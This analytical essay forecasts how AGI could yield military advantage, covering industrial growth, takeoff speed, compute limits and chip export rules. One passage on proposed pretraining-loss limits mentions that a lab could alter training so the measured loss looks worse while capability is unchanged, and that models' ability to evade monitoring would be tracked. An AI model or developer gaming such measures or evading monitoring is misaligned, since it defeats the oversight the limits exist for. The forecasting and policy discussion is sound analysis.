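Suppose AGI arrives in January 2030, robots are good enough two years later, and large-scale investment takes another year to begin. Based on the third row of the table, electricity output would then double by spring 2037 and quadruple by the second half of 2039. The production lag is a little over seven years for the first doubling and nine and a half for the second. A forecaster who assumed that output would double every year from January 2030 would expect it to reach 128 times its starting level by January 2037.

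### What a two-year head start is worth

Binder argues that if output doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start will produce four times as much as its rival. In general:

output advantage = 2^(head start / doubling time)

If output doubles every two years instead, the same head start gives only twice the output.

The formula assumes that both states began with economies of equal size and have finished the slow first doubling. In the first row of the table above, the leader quadruples its electricity after 6.2 years. A rival two years behind has just about doubled its own by then, so the leader has twice as much rather than four times. If the rival had started with twice as much industry, the two would be level.

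A rival could also catch up by consuming less. In Binder's simple model, an economy that invests half of its output grows half as fast as one that invests everything. If the leader invested half, a rival that started two years late and invested everything would catch up two years after it started. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race. Such states could presumably force their people to consume less.

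### Could AGI run the robots?

Binder thinks AGI would bring capable robots with it. An AI that can do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, and people have used remotely operated arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. On this account, what robots lack is intelligence. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* describes a failure at General Motors that fits this view. In 1985 the company was building a factory in Michigan meant to run without people, but the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and GM eventually closed it.

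Robot hardware may also limit how fast automated factories can expand. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI and robots could keep themselves going if every human died, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median is 50 years. Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot with every human ability, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Binder's model projects hundreds of millions of robots about eight years after full automation. Lee worries most about upkeep, since nobody would want a robot whose elbow motor wore out in a week. Battery life is another limit. Boston Dynamics' Spot robot runs for only about 90 minutes on a charge, according to The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026).

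An arms maker could keep some human staff, so it wouldn't need robots that could survive without people. Higher costs also wouldn't change Binder's result much. If robots cost ten times as much and their AI needed ten times the computing power, the doubling time with plants run as they are now would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Lee's objection is stronger if it takes a decade to learn how to make durable robots. A forecaster who finds that plausible should add a ten-year delay before the growth begins.

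### Jobs that resist automation

Many economists expect a few such jobs to hold back everything else. In a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks would leave total output finite. Growth in their fastest scenario rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). The blogger expects at least 30%. Even at 30% a year, the economy would take more than two and a half years to double.

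Binder replies that the people replaced by robots could do the remaining work. If one task in 20 still needed a human, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The argument is convincing for jobs that people can learn quickly, but less so for running a chip factory. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge isn't in textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge, since automating the work could be very profitable.

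Some of the economists' concern doesn't apply to arms production, because a shortage of babysitters might limit growth in national income without reducing the supply of artillery shells.

### Money, permits and materials

The first robots will need outside funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) argues that automation can finance itself only once the income from machines and AI generates enough saving to cover further investment. It also warns that automation may reduce workers' role in production faster than it replaces their savings. In Binder's model, however, only very low investment would stop growth. Electricity would still double in under six years if only a fifth of output were invested, assuming plants run around the clock and construction is not delayed.

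Companies may be slow to start, though. Playter, of Boston Dynamics, says in McKinsey's *From demos to deployment* that companies often need two to three years to get used to robots before they are ready to expand. In a war, a government could order them to move faster.

Binder argues that competition will keep regulation from stopping the growth. If one American state bans the robots, companies will build in another, and if the United States refuses them, China will gain. This is a good reason to expect that some country will allow the growth, but any particular government could still get its factories late. If half of output is invested, lengthening the average construction delay from six months to a year postpones the first doubling of electricity by 18 months.

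Minerals look like a smaller problem, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that mining copper for an economy five times today's size would take about twice as much equipment per tonne, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is the exception because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would make doubling times closer to two years than one.

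Chips are a more serious worry. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that chipmakers could double their output of advanced chips every year, because they rely on complex equipment with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's equipment to be the bottleneck, but admitted to not having investigated this in detail. A small industry can still delay a large one if extra money can't make the small one expand faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that other forecasts of explosive growth make a related assumption, that doubling capital always doubles output. Robots make that more plausible by removing the shortage of workers, but only if the supply of chips and all other inputs can double too.

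### Turning factories into weapons

Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones. But the calculation covers physical output in general, and the fastest-growing economy devotes much of its effort to construction, machinery and metals. A forecaster has to estimate separately how quickly that economy could switch to making weapons.

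How fast arms production grows depends partly on when the government switches from expanding industry to making weapons. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner who wants as much as possible of any one product in the distant future should first expand the industries that make growth fastest, and switch to the product only near the end. A government that did this would have few extra weapons for years, and a rival that saw what was coming might attack before the switch. Buying weapons early would take machines and metal away from growth. The weapons might also cost more than before, since Binder expects the investment boom to raise the prices of physical goods at first.

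Factories can also switch to making some weapons much more easily than others. A car-parts factory could probably make drone frames within months, but explosives, missile seekers and nuclear submarines need specialised plants. New designs would still need testing and approval, no matter how many robots were available to build them.

A state may not need an industrial explosion to rapidly expand production of a single type of weapon. In the Second World War cases that Denain and Rivière collected, human workers increased output fast enough to multiply it twentyfold in about two to five years. In Binder's model, doubling electricity once takes roughly as long. In the first few years, automated factories might therefore add little to the number of drones that a determined mobilisation could produce.

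Automated factories would help more when a state wanted enormous numbers of many things at once, as in Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the other delays matched those in the example above, automated industry would be unlikely to supply everything in that plan before the late 2030s.

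## Account for the speed of AI progress after the milestone

Binder's model holds technology fixed while the factories multiply, but AI would probably keep improving after AGI. Takeoff speed is how fast it goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A forecaster needs this as a separate input whenever the military outcome depends on superintelligence, because a date for AGI doesn't tell us how long the next step will take. The sum then has three parts:

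date of the military outcome = arrival date of AGI + time from AGI to superintelligence + military lag

When a military capability requires superintelligence, the lag in fielding it starts when superintelligence arrives. Suppose two forecasters expect AGI in January 2030, and both think a navy would then need three years from the arrival of superintelligence to field a submarine detector that only a superintelligence could invent. The first expects superintelligence six months after AGI, so the navy would field the detector in July 2033. The second expects it ten years after AGI, which moves the date to January 2043, nine and a half years later.

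The middle term should start at AGI even if the rapid progress begins earlier. For example, AI might automate AI research in January 2027, reach AGI in July 2028 and become superintelligent in January 2029. Only the last six months of that two-year period would come after AGI, so a forecaster who added two years to the AGI date would count 18 months twice.

### How AI research by AI could speed up progress

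An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the basic loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends largely on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

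Discoveries get harder, so each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the improved software also supplies twice as much effort per month. In a simple model with a fixed number of chips:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the first four take this long:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
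|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 7.5 years |

The software ends up 16 times better in every row. Progress accelerates until it meets some other limit if r is above one, and slows because of diminishing returns if r is below one.

80,000 Hours reports that, based on estimates from past research, r could be below one but has a good chance of being higher. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. But the evidence comes from years when people did the research, and r could fall as the easy discoveries run out.

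Eth and Davidson also examine two bottlenecks that are missing from the simple model. Training a new AI from scratch takes months, and testing many ideas for better algorithms takes a lot of computing power. If each training run takes four months and each generation of AI has to wait for the last, a company gets three generations a year however fast its AI works. And if a hundred times as many AI researchers share the same chips, each has a hundredth of the computing power for experiments.

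Eth and Davidson reply that the waits for training runs and experiments could keep shrinking, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. A fourfold gain in efficiency would cut a four-month training run to one month. But a company could instead use the gain to train a stronger model and still wait four months.

Recent practice gives their reply some support. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and many with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models were the most capable available when they came out, so the frontier has advanced without ever-larger training runs. His figure excludes the computing power Anthropic spent on experiments, which may be a limit that is harder to get around.

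### From months to decades

Eth and Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion was plausible but did not estimate its size. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. That leaves about a 40% chance of between three and ten years of progress, and about a 40% chance of three years or less.

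| AI progress within a year, at recent rates | Probability |
|---|---|
| Three years or less | About 40% |
| Three to ten years | About 40% |
| More than ten years | About 20% |

These probabilities apply if AI fully automates AI research, and they cover gains from software alone. The follow-up's model includes how much automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. Nobody has observed either quantity, so the percentages are informed guesses.

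80,000 Hours estimates that three years of algorithmic progress in one year would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and they would also be smarter. The estimate is based on the past five years, in which the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year because of better algorithms. It probably understates Davidson's case, because his "years of progress" include gains from added computing power as well as from software.

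Even the normal speed of software progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three to four times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year. The higher range is for matching a capability level that an earlier model already reached, which is easier than extending the frontier. Three years of progress is a 64-fold gain at four times a year, but about a 4,000-fold gain at 16 times a year. Two forecasters who both expect three years of progress in one year may therefore expect very different AI at the end of it.

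According to 80,000 Hours, people who have studied how fast AI will progress after the milestone fall into two main camps. The faster camp expects better algorithms to drive an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months. The slower camp, which includes more economists, expects progress to build up over five to 20 years as AI earns money that pays for more chips and robots. The standard example of the slower view is GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI. Better algorithms contribute very little in this scenario, so there is no sudden jump to superintelligence.

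The evidence is stronger for feedback through chips than for feedback through algorithms. 80,000 Hours cites research in which each doubling of investment in chips led to a fivefold increase in computing power. It also notes that AI companies' revenue has been growing slightly faster than their computing power. But chips take longer to make than software, and AI has to remain profitable enough to pay for them. If extra computing power stopped improving AI, or revenue fell short, capabilities would level off and superintelligence might never arrive.

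The two stories can also follow one another. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that if a software explosion fizzles out or never happens, AI could still speed up progress by improving chip technology and then by automating the whole supply chain. This acceleration would start more gradually but could become very fast.

AI experts give a 40–60% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than people within two years of AGI. These estimates are compatible, since someone can accept that AI would speed up its own development and still expect the process to take a decade. 80,000 Hours thinks the 10% figure is too low.

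### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions.

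GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right next piece of text a 37% chance, and 0.76 means 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70.

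Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

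This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broader measures of capability show no such break. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out a larger gap in the measure. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability index, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored worse, 137 against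 149.

Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining hardly improved between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

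It is also unclear how much of the acceleration was caused by AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, part of the acceleration came from OpenAI catching up to where it should have been, and progress should soon slow.

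The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. That would be a rival explanation for the speed-up that METR attributed mostly to AI.

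A one-off gain leaves AI improving faster, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. To tell them apart, researchers would have to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of human researchers and extra computing power, as METR (2026) explained in July. Capability scores also lag, because nobody can measure a gain until a model has it.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, an unusual set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

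*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with AI's performance on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark score shows how much research AI can do independently. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI could speed up research even if people still had to step in to help.

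Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in pretraining as soon as 2027. The evidence from 2026 makes an interval of a year or less easier to believe than it was in 2025. But no one knows what loss would correspond to superintelligence, and the catch-up explanation remains plausible, so forecasters should keep a substantial probability on intervals of five years or more.

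### Limits that could lengthen the interval

Pachocki published the loss record partly to support a proposal. As Kaplan summarises it, each laboratory could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the field will agree to such limits. If laboratories paused for six months at each of three limits, this would delay superintelligence by up to 18 months.

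The delay could be shorter if the limits covered only pretraining, because companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could also change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Lorica notes that laboratories could spend the pause finding better training methods, which might let them make up some of the lost time afterwards.

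Kaplan also proposes tracking the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Limits on these would be harder to get around. In early December 2026 the limits were still a proposal, so they belong in a forecast as a possible delay with its own probability.

### Fast and slow takeoff in military terms

A fast takeoff brings superintelligence sooner but gives armed forces little time to prepare. Under the earlier ranges for software adoption, AGI could take from two months to two and a half years to move from a laboratory to classified networks. If superintelligence followed six months after AGI, many officers might still be waiting for access to AGI and might not even know what was coming. Anthropic's loss record includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the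 November model is much more capable than anything the company has released.

In a slow takeoff, an armed force has time to build ships, train crews and change its doctrine while AI is still improving, so less of the lag remains when superintelligence arrives.

Suppose the navy's submarine detector needs six years of preparation, which can begin at AGI. The navy has to build drones to carry the detector, bases to service them and a network to collect their data. After that, it needs two years to test, produce and install the detector itself, which it can't start without superintelligence. Assume also that superintelligence doubles the speed of any preparation still to be done. If takeoff lasts less than six years:

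remaining lag = (6 − years from AGI to superintelligence) / 2 + 2

If takeoff lasts longer, the preparation is already finished and the remaining lag is two years. With AGI in January 2030, the results are:

| Time from AGI to superintelligence | Superintelligence | Remaining lag | Detector fielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | July 2030 | 4.75 years | April 2035 |
| 4 years | January 2034 | 3 years | January 2037 |
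| 10 years | January 2040 | 2 years | January 2042 |

The slowest takeoff has the shortest remaining lag but still gives the latest date for the detector. During the first six years, each extra year of takeoff shortens the lag by only half a year, so the date moves half a year later. After six years, the navy has nothing left to prepare, so each extra year of takeoff delays the detector by a full year.

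The result depends on how much superintelligence can speed up physical work. If it couldn't speed up the preparation at all, takeoffs of six months and four years would both give January 2038, because the navy would still have to wait for its drones and bases. An earlier superintelligence would only finish the design sooner.

The navy may also prepare for the wrong thing, since it can't know what a superintelligence will invent. If half of its work during the four-year takeoff proved useless, the remaining lag would grow from three years to four and the date would move to January 2038. General preparations, such as factories that can make many kinds of drone, should be less likely to go to waste than a fleet designed around one predicted sensor.

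Takeoff speed has a larger effect on the timing of outcomes that need little hardware. If a small team could turn superintelligence into a decisive cyber operation within six months, the operation would be possible by January 2031 after the fastest takeoff in the table and by July 2040 after the slowest. That gap is nine and a half years, compared with less than seven for the detector.

Agreed limits would also affect the two routes differently. Adding 18 months to the fastest takeoff would delay the cyber operation by the same amount, to July 2032, but the detector by only nine months, to January 2036, because the navy could keep building during the pause.

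## Check how much military work the available computing power allows

A small team with superintelligence might be able to carry out the cyber operation in that example. Designing the submarine detector could take many thousands of copies of the AI, working for months on simulations and test data. Every copy needs computing power, so a state with the best model could still lack the hardware to run enough copies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) also treats hardware as a possible limit on how widely a state can deploy AGI.

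AI companies use training compute to create a model and inference compute to run it. A model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Researchers compare a model's output with human labour by converting that output into AI-worker equivalents, the number of full-time employees needed to do the same amount of work on tasks the AI can do.

### From chips to copies

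A simple formula gives the number of copies that a set of chips can run:

copies running at once = usable operations per second ÷ operations per token ÷ tokens per second per copy

Suppose a country has a million chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations (additions or multiplications) per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they average only 20% of that speed. The country's model needs 2×10¹² operations for each token, and each copy of the model produces 50 tokens per second.

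| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 million chips × 10¹⁵ operations × 20% | 2×10²⁰ usable operations per second |
| Divide by 2×10¹² operations per token | 100 million tokens per second |
| Divide by 50 tokens per second per copy | 2 million copies |
| Give 10% to military work | 200,000 copies |
| Each task needs 100 times more reasoning | The output of 2,000 copies |

In the last row, the armed forces still run 200,000 copies. But on hard problems the AI must reason at length, try several approaches and check its answers, so the copies finish only as many tasks as 2,000 would on easy problems. They still match a large design office, but fall far short of the billions of automated scientists that Aschenbrenner imagined.

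### Memory lowers the number

The formula counts only arithmetic, so its result is an upper bound. Each copy also has to store a record of what it has read and written in fast memory next to the processor. If that memory fills up, the chips can't run more copies even if they could handle the extra arithmetic.

An H100 has about 90 gigabytes of this memory, so a million of them have about 90 million. Suppose the model's parameters fill half of that, because every group of chips needs its own set. If each copy's record takes 50 gigabytes, the other half has room for 900,000 copies. If the copies work with longer documents and each record takes 200 gigabytes, only 225,000 fit.

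Military tasks such as planning a campaign would involve very long records, as the work of commercial agents already does. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, used 7.3 trillion tokens, while people used 1.4 trillion. The agents were mostly rereading what they had already seen. Keeping that record in memory saves arithmetic but takes up a lot of space.

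Running each copy of a model faster also means running fewer copies. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that 1,000 hypothetical inference chips of 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast setting makes each copy 30 times quicker but reduces total output by about 93%. That loss would be worth accepting on a ship under missile attack, but not at an intelligence agency reading old intercepts.

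### The calculation with 2026 figures

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that companies use 5–30% of their chips' capacity when running models, and that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

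| Input | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 15 million | 15 million |
| Share of capacity used | 5% | 30% |
| Operations per token | 6×10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Copies at 50 tokens per second | 25 million | 900 million |

These totals assume that every chip in the world runs models. Epoch AI estimates that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power was used to run models in 2025, and the rest went to training and experiments. At that share, the range falls to between 11 million and 400 million.

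*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips could be supplied, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once.

Dean projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. With the cautious and generous inputs above, the formula implies that this stock could run 170 million to 6 billion copies. The top of the memory-based range barely reaches the bottom of this one. Some of the difference may be due to frontier models having grown since GPT-5, but the difference is still a good reason to use the memory-based figures for tasks with long records.

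### How many workers is that?

Converting tokens into an equivalent number of human workers adds even more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, then compared that output with human work in three ways.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make the models' output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a programmer an hour. By that standard, the same output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI combined the first two methods into its estimate of 7 million workers.

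01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reached a similar number for the whole world. One of its methods divides the AI industry's $90 billion in annual revenue by the yearly cost of an AI employee working 40 hours a week. This measures how much AI work customers were buying, which can be far less than the chips could do.

| Estimate | What it covers | Number |
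|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Workers OpenAI could deploy | 7 million (90% range: 400,000 to about 300 million) |
| 01.me, March 2026 | Workers worldwide | 6.8 million |
| Dean, April 2025 | Superintelligent researchers at the leading company in late 2027 | About 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Working hours of top models on chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 140–700 million full-time workers |
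| Li and Bye, October 2026 | The same chips running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion full-time workers |

Li and Bye count more human-equivalent workers than agents because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee. They don't adjust for how fast or how well agents work.

Dean's row is a projection that predates all of the 2026 data. Its hardware forecast has held up well, since Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, which is close to The Decoder's figure. The projection about superintelligent researchers is much more speculative.

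A forecaster shouldn't put any of these totals straight into a military estimate. A better method is to measure how many tokens the AI uses on a sample of the actual work, such as checking one missile design, and multiply by the number of designs.

### Who else wants the chips

The 10% military share in the example was invented, and the real share could be much smaller. Dean guessed how the leading AI company would divide its computing power.

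| Use | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 20% |
| Producing training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

If an armed force got a tenth of the computing power set aside for customers at the end of 2027, it would have 1.3% of the company's total. In Dean's projection that would still equal about 200,000 H100s, but AI research would get almost 50 times as much. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence would be reluctant to give up research chips, and its government might agree.

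Businesses would also bid for the chips. Li and Bye calculate that serving paying customers with only 20% of the projected computing power would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. They think demand may not grow that fast. If it doesn't, there will be a glut, and armed forces could rent chips cheaply.

Military users then have to divide their share among themselves. Suppose an intelligence agency wants the AI to read a billion intercepted messages a day, averaging 500 tokens each, which is about 5.8 million tokens per second. The military share in the first example was 10 million tokens per second. If reading a token takes as much computing power as writing one, this job would use more than half of that share and leave the rest for weapons designers.

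In an emergency, a government could take chips from less important work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Dean thought that Google and Meta used most of their AI computing power for recommendation systems, which choose the videos and advertisements people see. Reassigning those chips would add a lot of military capacity without slowing AI research, though some of them may have too little memory for the largest models.

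### Secret work and battlefield work need their own computers

A government may not be able to use all the chips it controls for secret work. That work has to run on separate, guarded computers, and a commercial data centre full of other customers' data can't be converted quickly. Mazol's complaint about the shortage of secure computers suggests that this already limits the Pentagon.

Large models are hard to run at the front because of the size of the hardware they need. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. That requires at least 12 H100s, which would draw about 12 kilowatts by Dean's figures. A warship could easily supply this power, and a command post with a generator probably could too, but a small drone can't carry or power the chips.

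The drone therefore has to run a much smaller model or reach a large one over a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. The number of copies in distant data centres then makes little difference. The number of onboard computers the army can buy matters more, and an attack drone destroys its computer on every successful mission. At $300 each, the price of the Ukrainian module described earlier, computers for 200,000 drones would cost $60 million. An army can afford that, so for this route chips are mostly a production problem, like motors and batteries.

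### How long it takes to get more

Data centres can go up quickly. In 2024 xAI got its first 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis in about four months by using an existing factory building and bringing in gas turbines. Larger sites take longer because they need so much electricity. According to Epoch AI (2026), the largest are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and new power plants and transmission lines often take several years to build.

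Chip plants take longer to build than data centres. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A reasonable estimate is six months to three years for a large data centre and three to five years for a chip plant.

Memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, are in the shortest supply. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, which makes the processors. A government could order factories to make AI processors instead of phone processors, but the extra AI processors would be useless without memory to go with them.

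TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that most new memory plants won't open until 2027 or 2028. Analysts expect supply to cover only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. The chairman of the group that owns SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

A state that reached AGI in 2028 and only then ordered a chip plant would get no chips from it until 2031 at the earliest. Until then it would have to use the chips it already had and those on their way. That could still be a great many, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months.

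### The remote-access rule and China's supply

The United States limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says the rule aligns remote access with existing limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. Data centres that already served such companies have 90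 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model, but in the first worked example they would run about 1,500 copies, enough for a sizeable team of hackers.

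The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones. Training a large model needs thousands of closely connected chips, but copies of a model doing separate tasks can run in separate places. A customer that spread its work over several unlinked sites might therefore stay under the threshold at each. The rule is likely to hinder Chinese training more than small-scale use.

China's armed forces would probably not do secret work in a rented data centre in Malaysia anyway. But when Chinese companies move their commercial work abroad, they free up chips at home. If the rule forces that work back to China, the armed forces will face more competition for domestic chips.

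Other American rules have moved in different directions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes a January 2026 change that lets officials consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stressed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

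Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

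If the United States gave 10% of its chips to military work, China would have to give 72% of its own to match it. A Chinese government that expected a war might well do that for a few months, but it would seriously harm the country's companies and AI research.

### Which routes run short

Computing power limits the routes to a military outcome very unevenly.

| Route | How much computing power limits it | Why |
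|---|---|---|
| Autonomy in small drones | Little | Each drone runs a small model on its own cheap chip |
| Planning and targeting for headquarters | Little | A few thousand copies could serve every large headquarters |
| Cyber attacks on known flaws | Little | Each attack is cheap |
| Reading all intercepts and sensor data | A lot | The data never stop coming |
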